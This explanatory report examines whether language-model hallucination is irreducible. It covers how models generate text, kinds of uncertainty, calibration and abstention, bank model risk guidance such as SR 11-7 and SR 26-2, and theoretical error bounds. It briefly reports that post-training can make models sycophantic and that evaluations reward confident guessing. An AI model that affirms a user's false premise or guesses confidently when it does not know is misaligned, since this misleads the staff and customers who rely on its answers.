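# Whether hallucination is irreducible model uncertainty, and how to measure, bound and disclose it under model risk rules

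## What hallucination, uncertainty and model risk mean

A language model learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and companies use them to answer questions, summarise documents and draft letters. Some of what they write is false but reads as smoothly as what is true. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact.

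Hallucination is a particular concern for banks. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a financial chatbot that misstates an insurance coverage limit; the bank can lose money, breach a regulation and damage its reputation. Banks have long checked the mathematical models they rely on, a practice called model risk management. How well that practice can handle hallucination depends partly on whether more training might remove it or some of it would remain whatever anyone does.

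### How a language model produces an answer

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Pesaranghader and Li, who work at the Canadian bank CIBC, use the sentence "The Bank of Canada is expected to ___ interest rates", for which a model might give "raise" a probability of 0.6, "cut" 0.3 and "hold" 0.1. The software then either takes the most likely token every time or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. With sampling, the same request produces "raise" about six times in ten and "cut" about three. The software adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

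The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write this as

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given the words so far". A three-word answer whose words had probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5 therefore has a probability of 0.27.

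This procedure does not look up facts. The 0.6 for "raise" describes how text of this kind tends to continue, and it will match the real chance of a rate rise only if the training text happened to contain good evidence about it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* likewise attributes fluent, confident errors to the model predicting plausible continuations rather than retrieving verified facts.

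The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The resulting base model reproduces the patterns of its training text, including the mistakes, and has no information about events after the collection stopped. In post-training, the developer adjusts the base model further, typically by rewarding answers that human raters prefer, so that it follows instructions and makes fewer false statements. This stage can introduce new faults, such as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. A loan officer who types "the limit is 90%, right?" may get a yes for that reason alone.

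### Answers that contradict the prompt, and answers that contradict the world

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Such errors are extrinsic hallucinations, which are answers that contradict the training data or the outside world. A reader can't detect them from the question and answer alone.

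The same paper reports asking models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. These are intrinsic hallucinations because they contradict the user's prompt, and anyone can catch them by rereading it.

The causes differ too. A language model receives "DEEPSEEK" as chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) rather than letters, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right number. That method cannot supply a birthday that was missing from the training text. These models all date from early 2025, but later ones made similar errors. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different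 wrong answers.

In office work, the supplied text is more often a document than a word. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article said the regulator approved it in 2019. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, make a similar distinction in different terms, separating failures of factuality, where the answer conflicts with the world, from failures of faithfulness, where it conflicts with the instruction, the supplied context or its own logic. An answer can have either failure without the other. For example, if the model is given last year's policy document, a faithful answer may still be wrong, and checking it against the document will not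 reveal the error.

Researchers also disagree about whether an error counts as a hallucination when the answer is suitably qualified. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) object to calling every factual error a hallucination and want to keep the word for confident errors, meaning those without a suitable qualification. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong and 4 of those 10 carry a clear warning that they may be, the hallucination rate is 10% under the wider definition and 6% under the narrower one.

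### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians have long distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation inherent in what is being studied, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data or a better model could supply.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the difference with a coin and a word. Someone who speaks no Swahili and is told that *kichwa* means either "head" or "tail" should put 50% on each meaning, just as they would put 50% on each side of a fair coin. After checking a dictionary, they can put 100% on "head", but the coin stays at 50%. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that training a language model on more text does not help it predict the coin toss either.

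Kalai's birthday is the same kind of unknown as *kichwa*, because it is a fixed fact that the model's training did not supply. Most questions a bank's staff would ask about written policy also have fixed answers that the training did not supply.

Read strictly, the phrase "irreducible model uncertainty" is close to a contradiction. Kang and colleagues use "model uncertainty" as another name for epistemic uncertainty, which can in principle be reduced. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the term more narrowly, for uncertainty about which type of model to fit, which they also class as reducible. More loosely, the phrase can mean error that remains after people have tried a stated set of remedies, but then the remedies have to be named. For example, a model can't learn Kalai's birthday from more training on the same text, but somebody could easily find it out by writing to Kalai.

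An observer who knew the coin's full physical state at the moment of the toss could predict the result better than chance, and the aleatoric uncertainty would become epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this example that *Kichwa* and the coin differ only relative to some description of the problem. Similarly, if a bank's staff ask "What is the limit?" about mortgages half the time and about car loans the other half, no model can do better than 50% on the question as typed. Adding the name of the product removes the ambiguity.

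### Confidence, abstention and coverage

Many systems can attach a confidence score to an answer, and there are two separate things to want from such a score.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. If confidence scores are well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers scored 0.8 are correct.

Discrimination is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. In a simple example from Yona and colleagues, a system gives every answer a score of 0.6, and 60% of its answers are right. The score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. A score can also discriminate without being calibrated. If the same system scored every right answer 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, a user could separate them perfectly, but the scores would badly overstate how often the system was right.

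The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A constant score of 0.6 gives an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing, while the 0.99/0.98 system has a perfect AUROC of 1. Most values in the published results on factual questions that Yona and colleagues reviewed were between 0.70 and 0.85.

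Discrimination matters because a system can use its score to decide when to abstain, which means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". Abstaining when the score is low reduces errors but leaves some people without an answer. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. If it declines 20 questions in 100, its coverage is 80%, and if 4 of the 80 answers are wrong, then 5% of its answers are false but only 4% of the questions led to a false answer. Both error rates are correct, so readers need to know which one is being reported.

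To reduce errors by abstaining, a system that discriminates poorly between its correct and wrong answers must withhold many correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated system with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To cut that rate to 5%, the system had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### Model risk, and a bank's assistant

US bank regulators define model risk as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models" in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026. The harm can come from decisions based on a model's output, so a sound model can still carry high risk if it is used for the wrong purpose. The guidance covers models that turn data into numerical estimates, such as the likelihood that a borrower will default. It excludes generative AI, which includes language models.

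Formal checks on models grew as banks based more of their judgements on calculations that few people inside the bank could inspect. In May 2000 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, sent their chief executives a bulletin setting out principles for validation. Validation is an independent check of whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. The bulletin, *Model Validation* (2000), cited the risk of relying on financial models that nobody had properly validated or tested as the reason for the principles.

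The financial crisis of 2007–2009 widened the concern. Many risk models had failed to predict the losses, but according to one report on the stricter rules that followed in 2011, regulators blamed misuse of the models more than the models themselves. They wanted attention from boards and senior managers, not only from technical staff. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, and its chief executive acknowledged that a newly introduced risk model had been inadequate.

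Suppose a bank gives its staff a language model assistant that answers questions about lending policy, such as how large a loan may be relative to the value of a house or which documents a self-employed applicant must provide. Staff ask it about 1,000 questions a day in ordinary language and act on its short answers. If an answer includes a limit that is not in the policy, a loan officer may approve a loan that the bank forbids or turn away a customer whom it would have accepted. If the assistant answers every question, each percentage point of error means about ten wrong answers a day.

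### Three claims about what can be removed

When the people who must approve such an assistant ask whether hallucination is irreducible, they are asking about three claims, and evidence for one does not settle the others.

One claim is that training alone cannot remove hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model will make certain errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Their proof covers only pretraining. How much post-training can correct these errors has to be tested, and depends on what developers reward.

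A far stronger claim is that no method can remove hallucination, whether by looking things up, checking answers or declining to give them. Cossio endorses a proof of this for any language model that a computer can run. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, rejects the conclusion in *Why language models hallucinate*. It accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer, but argues that a model can abstain from those. The two sides use different standards of success. The proof requires the one correct output for every possible input, while OpenAI does not count "I don't know" as a hallucination.

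The remaining claim is that people can measure and bound whatever hallucination is left. For the lending assistant, they would need to state what share of its answers to real staff questions is wrong, how precise that figure is, and how many questions the assistant must decline to keep the share below a chosen limit. This could be possible even if no method ever eliminates the errors. It could also be impossible for a very accurate system if the questions change faster than people can grade the answers.

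## Which model risk rules cover language models and what they ask

No US model risk rule requires a bank to measure how often the lending assistant hallucinates. US bank regulators rewrote their guidance on models in April 2026 and left out generative AI. Regulators in the United Kingdom, Canada, Singapore and the European Union have broader rules, but none of them has set a maximum error rate for language models.

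### SR 11-7 and the uncertainty in every model

For fifteen years the main US text was SR 11-7, a supervision and regulation (SR) letter that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. The letter, titled *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2011), attributes "some degree of uncertainty and inaccuracy" to every model, since a model can only approximate the real world. The agencies expected a bank to show that it understood this uncertainty and allowed for it.

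In the longer guidance attached to the letter, the Federal Reserve and the OCC explained how banks can account for model uncertainty. Sometimes a bank can quantify the uncertainty, for example with a confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values around an estimate. Reporting a range avoids a false impression of precision. At other times the bank can only describe its judgement in words. In either case, it can then adjust the model's output to be more cautious, give the output less weight, or use the model only alongside another source.

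The agencies warned that an extreme value taken from a badly estimated distribution may not be conservative, so a bank that calls its outputs conservative should define the term and measure how conservative they are. If the lending assistant's developers told it to quote the lower limit whenever it was unsure, loan officers would approve fewer forbidden loans but also turn away customers whom the policy accepts.

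The 2011 guidance also states that "model risk cannot be eliminated", even with skilled modelling and robust validation. The agencies offered this as a working assumption about models in general, without proof. Bank supervisors had therefore accepted permanent error long before the question of hallucination arose. A bank could use an imperfect model if it limited the uses, monitored the model's performance, revised it over time and checked its results against other information. An argument that some hallucination is irreducible would not, by itself, have disqualified a language model under SR 11-7.

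Validation had three parts:

- Checking conceptual soundness meant reviewing the model's design and the evidence for it.
- Ongoing monitoring meant checking that the model still worked as products, customers and markets changed.
- Outcomes analysis meant comparing the model's outputs with what actually happened.

The bank set its own thresholds for acceptable error and was supposed to redevelop a model if its results consistently fell outside them. It also had to review each model at least once a year. If it lacked the data to validate a model before use, it had to document that, tell users and senior management, and add other controls to compensate.

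One test the agencies recommended to banks applies to language models almost unchanged. The tester makes small changes to a model's inputs, because an unexpectedly large change in the output can indicate an unstable model. For the lending assistant, a validator could reword a question about loan limits several ways and check whether the limit in the answer stays the same.

### What SR 26-2 kept and dropped

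On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is shorter and less demanding. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that it contains no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" caused by poor management of model risk.

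SR 26-2 drops the earlier passage on uncertainty and inaccuracy, along with the advice on confidence intervals, ranges of outputs and conservative adjustments. It uses the word "uncertainty" only in a warning about using a model beyond its intended purpose. It still includes the statement that "material model risk can remain" after rigorous validation. The agencies suggest that users of a model's output understand and communicate its limitations, monitor its performance, review from time to time whether it is still relevant, and supplement it with other analysis. A later section covers how a bank might word such a limitation for the assistant's users.

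The agencies have also kept the three parts of validation, in looser form. For conceptual soundness, they now accept that reviewing a model's theory may be less practical than other checks, such as comparing the model with others or measuring its interpretability (how far people can understand why it gave an output). This flexibility would suit a language model, because nobody can work out from its billions of parameters which policy questions it will get wrong.

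Outcomes analysis would be harder to apply to language models. When a bank predicts that a borrower will default, the borrower eventually repays or doesn't, and the bank learns whether it was right. If a language model gives a loan officer a wrong answer about lending policy, the officer may act on it for months, and the bank finds out only if someone compares the answer with the policy. To get the "real-world outcomes" that SR 26-2 refers to, the bank would need people or software to grade the answers.

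SR 26-2 also drops the annual review. The timing of validation now depends on the model's purpose, its method, how often it changes and what data the bank has. Validation generally comes before first use, but the agencies allow an exception for urgent business needs if the bank gives closer attention to the model's limitations in the meantime.

The agencies acknowledge that a bank may never see the code, data or methodology of a model it buys from a vendor. They still describe validation as important, and sound practice includes understanding the model's design, development data and performance. A bank that rents a language model from its developer usually can't examine the training text, so it would have to rely mostly on its own tests of the model's answers.

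A smaller change is that the 2026 definition of model risk refers only to adverse financial consequences. In 2011 the agencies also listed damage to a bank's reputation as a possible consequence. The Federal Reserve had already announced in June 2025 that it would drop reputational risk from its examination programmes. A hallucination that embarrassed a bank without costing it money would fall outside the new definition.

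### Whether a written answer is a "quantitative estimate"

Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic AI systems take actions, such as sending a payment, as well as producing text. Even without that footnote, it would be unclear whether the lending assistant counted as a model.

Both versions of the guidance define a model as a quantitative method that uses certain kinds of theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". The 2026 definition adds "complex", drops "mathematical" from the list of theories, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new definition as narrower than the old one.

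A language model arguably fits the definition of a model, because the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens are quantitative estimates produced by a statistical method. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC described a model as having one component that makes estimates and another that translates them into "useful business information". On this reading, the probabilities are the estimates and the written answer is the translation.

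The argument against it is stronger. The 2011 definition allowed inputs in words, or based on expert judgement, "provided that the output is quantitative in nature". The assistant's output is a sentence, which may contain a number, such as a loan limit of 80%. But that number is a restatement of the policy, not an estimate. The probabilities used to generate the sentence describe which words are likely to follow, and no bank official uses them to estimate a business quantity.

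Whether a language model meets the definition of a model could depend on its use. If the bank asked the same language model to read loan files and return each applicant's probability of default, the output would be a quantitative estimate in the ordinary sense, and SR 11-7 would have covered it. SR 26-2 would not, because footnote 3 excludes generative AI regardless of its output. The agencies probably thought that some generative systems met the definition, since otherwise they would hardly have needed the footnote.

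SR 26-2 can also cover one part of a product and not another, because it still applies to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. If the bank adds a separate statistical classifier that estimates the probability that each of the assistant's answers is wrong, the classifier could count as a model even though the language model would not.

A footnote in SR 11-7 stated that more qualitative approaches, which fell outside its definition of a model, "should also be subject to a rigorous control process". Footnote 3 of SR 26-2 is weaker. It states that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide which controls it applies to tools that the guidance doesn't cover. Neither footnote specifies the controls.

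### What US examiners have to work with

In the OCC's bulletin on the new guidance, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies announced that they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management generally and, in particular, banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They did not announce the questions. Two months later, The Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned, and there is no clear sign that it has come out since. The request will impose no new rules, because agencies use such requests to gather views before they decide whether to act.

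The OCC acted first, issuing a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November 2026. Following a recent executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) notes that the model risk guidance already applies to non-generative AI, so the framework is more relevant to generative and agentic AI.

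Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The lending assistant falls between the two. It can't approve a loan, but loan officers act on its answers, and a wrong limit could affect every application of that type until someone notices.

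Some model risk principles "may be instructive" for these systems too, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may adapt the principles to how often the system changes, how much it depends on outside suppliers, and its non-determinism (the same question can produce different answers). The framework also suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. For example, an assistant with a low average error rate could still be unsafe if its few errors were all about the largest loans.

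Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks. It also does not bind the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. Many smaller banks also answer to state regulators, which supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the state regulators' umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use.

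### How other rules treat the same assistant

Banks outside the United States face rules with wider definitions. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) set out its principles in supervisory statement SS1/23. Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has rewritten its Guideline E-23, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has proposed guidelines on AI risk. The EU's AI Act is a general law that applies to some banking uses. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 600-1, a guide to generative AI risks in any industry.

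| Text | What it covers | Status and force |
|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 (US) | Models that produce quantitative estimates, mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets; not generative AI | Issued April 2026; not enforceable in itself |
| SS1/23 (UK) | Models with numerical or qualitative outputs, at firms with approval to use their own models for capital requirements | In effect since May 2024; supervisory expectations |
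| E-23 (Canada) | Models, including AI, at federally regulated financial institutions | Final text September 2025, effective 1 May 2027; a guideline that OSFI supervises against |
| MAS guidelines (Singapore) | AI at all financial institutions, including generative AI and agents | Consultation draft November 2025; guidelines, not law |
| EU AI Act | High-risk uses, including assessing a person's creditworthiness | Law, with fines; high-risk duties originally due August 2026 |
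| NIST AI 600-1 (US) | Generative AI in any organisation | Published July 2024; voluntary |

The British definition of a model takes most of its wording from SR 11-7, but the PRA added that a model's output may be quantitative or qualitative. A system that answers in sentences can therefore be a model, which the American definition leaves open. SS1/23 deals with uncertainty partly through "post-model adjustments", which are changes a bank makes to a model's output when the model doesn't adequately reflect some risk or uncertainty. This works well for numbers, since a bank can raise a forecast of losses by a tenth if it thinks the forecast is too low, but it can't scale a false sentence in the same way. The PRA's other remedies, such as restricting what the model is used for, fit the lending assistant better.

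OSFI went further in the new E-23, which defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI and machine learning methods, that processes input data to generate results. The results need not be numbers. OSFI expects institutions to rate each model's risk, using factors such as its complexity, autonomy and effect on customers, and to match their controls to the rating. From May 2027, a bank that runs the same assistant in Toronto and New York will have to manage it as a model in Toronto, but the American model risk guidance will not cover it.

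The MAS draft covers the use of AI, so its scope doesn't depend on the definition of a model. MAS proposes that institutions keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. Reliance matters for hallucination. The bank relies on the assistant much less if loan officers check every answer against the policy than if they act on the answer directly. Under the proposal, MAS would give institutions twelve months to comply after it issues the final version.

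The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a published accuracy figure. Developers of high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and declare that level, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe the system's limitations. The Act does not specify what level is appropriate or whether declining to answer counts as an error, so the declared figure could depend heavily on how the developer treats abstention.

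These duties may not apply to the lending assistant. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores. An assistant that only restates policy probably isn't covered, but one that tells staff whether a named applicant qualifies might be. The Act originally applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses of this kind, until December 2027 at the latest.

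NIST AI 600-1 describes hallucination more directly than the other texts do. It uses the term "confabulation", defined as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users. NIST, too, attributes the problem to the way generative models produce text. It advises organisations to check the sources and citations in a system's outputs, both before and after release, and not to judge a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests. A short informal trial by a few of a bank's managers would not satisfy that advice. But the document is voluntary, and it sets no threshold either.

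### Sensible restraint, or a missing standard

Defenders of the American exclusion point to the speed of change. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that the agencies left generative AI out because it is developing too fast for any fixed framework, not necessarily because they think it needs no governance. Detailed tests written for the language models of 2026 might be obsolete within a year or two, but banks would still be paying to run them if the guidance lasted as long as SR 11-7, which stayed in force for fifteen years.

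Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, adds that examiners don't need new rules because they already have tools they can apply to AI. The general principles of validation support this view. Independent review, testing against outcomes and monitoring after release all make sense for a language model, and footnote 3 doesn't stop a bank from using them.

Critics say banks must now work out the hard parts alone. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes this argument, especially about agentic AI. In October 2025, the Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* rejected a comprehensive overhaul of the rules but urged regulators to clarify how the existing model risk guidance applies to AI. Six months later, the agencies answered that it does not apply to generative AI.

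The timing also gives the critics some support, because the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI just as banks may start to use it for decisions where errors are more serious. Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) describes a report from that spring in which the OCC expected that banks might extend these systems to "material financial decisions". The OCC also warned that the systems are hard to explain and that the industry's methods for validating them are still evolving.

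Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that state attorneys general were asking Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. That complaint was about AI-enabled risks in general, but it also applies to hallucination. If a bank released the lending assistant without measuring its errors, an examiner could not cite SR 26-2 against the bank and would have to find a broken law or an unsafe or unsound practice, which is much easier after losses have occurred.

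The critics are right that something is missing, but footnote 3 is only part of the reason. If the agencies had kept generative AI within SR 26-2, banks would have gained a common description of good practice but still faced no criticism for ignoring it. Even at its most demanding, SR 11-7 left each bank to choose its own limit for acceptable error. A bank that wants such a limit for the lending assistant has to set one itself, and to do that it needs to know which of the assistant's errors it could remove.

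## Why training on text leaves false answers

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, even if its training text is error-free. They link the error rate to how many of these facts appear only once in that text. They also argue that post-training leaves many of these errors in place because the usual tests reward guessing. This argument about incentives has less support than the proof, whose assumptions a reader can check one by one.

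### Judging answers and producing them

A language model can avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by copying random sentences from an error-free training text. But neither kind of model achieves the goal of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the language that the training text came from, including sentences missing from the text. A model that matched those probabilities perfectly would also make no errors, but training it would take a prohibitive amount of text. The proof therefore has to cover the models in between, which learn well from a limited sample.

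Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task they call Is-It-Valid, in which a learner labels statements as valid or not. Half the statements are valid ones from the training distribution, and half are plausible errors picked at random. A good enough learner can tell that "There are 2 D's in LADDER" is valid and "There are 3 L's in SPELL" is an error, because spelling follows rules. "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" is also an error, but a learner that has never read about him cannot tell that from the sentence.

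Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. Kalai and colleagues set a threshold of 1 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong dates, so the model counts as accepting a date if it gives that date a probability above 1/364, and as rejecting it otherwise. They then prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − max|V|/min|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model writes an error, and err_IIV is the share of test items that it misclassifies. |V| is the number of valid responses to a question, and |E| is the number of wrong ones. The formula uses the largest |V| and the smallest |E| across all questions. The last term, δ (delta), measures a kind of miscalibration.

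The factor of two comes from the test's mix of items. Half the items about a person's birthday are errors, spread evenly over the 364 wrong dates, so each wrong date makes up 1/728 of the items. The model accepts a date only if it gives that date a probability above 1/364. It therefore writes any wrong date it accepts more than twice as often as that date appears in the test.

The model can also go wrong by rejecting valid statements. Suppose it rejects statements that make up 40% of the training distribution. Half the test items are valid statements, so the model misclassifies 20% of all items this way. If δ is zero, statements it would reject also make up 40% of what it writes. Very few of those can be valid, because the model gives each rejected answer a probability of at most 1/364. Nearly all of that 40% must therefore be errors, which is twice the 20% of test items it misclassified.

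The bound is tight for a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday but always gives a date. The model assigns each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365, which is just under the threshold, so it rejects them all. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 1/2. Doubling that rate and subtracting 1/364 gives an error rate of at least 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

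### Why pretraining makes delta small

δ depends on the answers to which the model gives a probability above the threshold. It is the difference between their share of the training distribution and their share of the model's own output. If they make up 70% of the training distribution and 60% of the output, δ is 0.1.

A small δ is a much weaker requirement than calibrated confidence scores, because it involves a single threshold and even a model that has learned nothing can meet it. For example, a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would have a δ of zero.

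Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because it minimises a loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to passage x. In the example above, the model gives too little probability to its favoured answers. Multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and shrinking the others so that the total stays at 1, would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues calculate that the slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier, measured at 1, has magnitude exactly δ. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss until δ is close to zero, as long as the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

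OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning during post-training made the match worse. However, Kalai and Vempala (2023) caution in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that calibration on a multiple-choice test differs from the calibration of freely generated text in the proofs.

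The inequality also implies that a model that makes no errors on facts it could not have learned must have a large δ, meaning that its probabilities no longer match those of its training text. Post-training can deliberately increase δ, for instance by teaching the model to say "I don't know" more often than people do in writing.

### Facts that the training text states once

To turn the inequality into a number, one needs to know how many questions the model could not have learned to answer. Kalai and Vempala found a way to estimate this from the training text alone, and the 2025 paper extended their result to models that respond to questions and can abstain. The estimate is the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples that state a fact found only once in the training data. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

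err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate comes from the Good–Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once. The estimated chance that her next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught yet is then 20%. If she set aside one of the 100 at random, there would be a 20% chance that its species didn't appear among the other 99, and the next butterfly she catches is in much the same position as the one set aside.

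With large samples, the singleton rate accurately estimates the chance that the next example will be something new. Under the guarantee that Kalai and colleagues cite, a rate computed from a million examples will be within about 0.6 percentage points of the true chance at least 99% of the time.

In the theorem, the right answer to each question is random and independent of every other answer, so the training text carries no information about any answers it leaves out. Kalai and colleagues point out that one can therefore imagine choosing the missing answers after training. Whatever the model accepts or rejects, it will then misjudge, on average, half the Is-It-Valid items on those questions. Doubling the resulting error rate across all items gives a rate close to the share of questions that training left unanswered, which the singleton rate estimates.

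Take birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates per person. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third depends on the number of training examples:

| Training examples (N) | Third term | Lower bound on error, before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.329 | none (the result is negative) |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

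The bound is smaller at a million examples because its third term makes a generous allowance for chance variation, which is greater in a small sample. It does not mean that the model makes fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and, for unseen questions, either abstains or guesses evenly among the possible answers. With a million examples, its error rate would be at most about 0.21. The singleton rate is therefore close to the best that a calibrated model can achieve on facts of this kind. In the proofs published with the *Nature* version, this model has a δ of zero at every threshold, not only at the one the theorem uses.

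Collecting more text may not lower the singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural distributions a roughly constant fraction of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Developers also remove duplicates from training text, which can turn a repeated fact into a singleton.

### Where the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, which is unrelated to any other answer and can be written in only one way. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask the same mix of questions that the text answers. Real text breaks all of these assumptions. Some of the failures make the bound too low, and others make it irrelevant.

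Errors in the training text can add to a model's false answers, because the model may learn them. The bound still holds as a minimum when this happens. Kalai and colleagues also expect more hallucination when a fact can be written in several ways. Post-training can correct some of the falsehoods a model learns from text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, because these are often well known enough for people to notice them.

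A model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can tell whether 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen that comparison. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on such facts, or on facts that the training text repeats. They give published articles as an example of repeated facts, because authors, universities and indexes all list them. Language models are nonetheless notorious for inventing references, so that failure must have other causes, such as a model too small to store all the titles.

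A model can also miss a pattern that exists. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, a standard method in the 1980s, which predicted each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence starting with "He" should end with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of", so it makes the same prediction for both and must get at least half of them wrong. Better models removed that error without any new facts, and the same kind of improvement let DeepSeek-R1 count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

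Many questions are neither settled by a rule nor as arbitrary as a person's birthday. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that scientific knowledge makes some untested claims more plausible than others. If all unseen statements were equally likely to be true, a language model would have almost no chance of making a discovery. They trained models to propose changes to DNA sequences and chemical formulas with given properties, then checked the proposals against results that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoff. Models trained on data with more singletons made more correct discoveries. On their analysis, a model proposing claims that each have an even chance of being true should make about one discovery for each hallucination, whereas the original theorem predicts almost only hallucinations.

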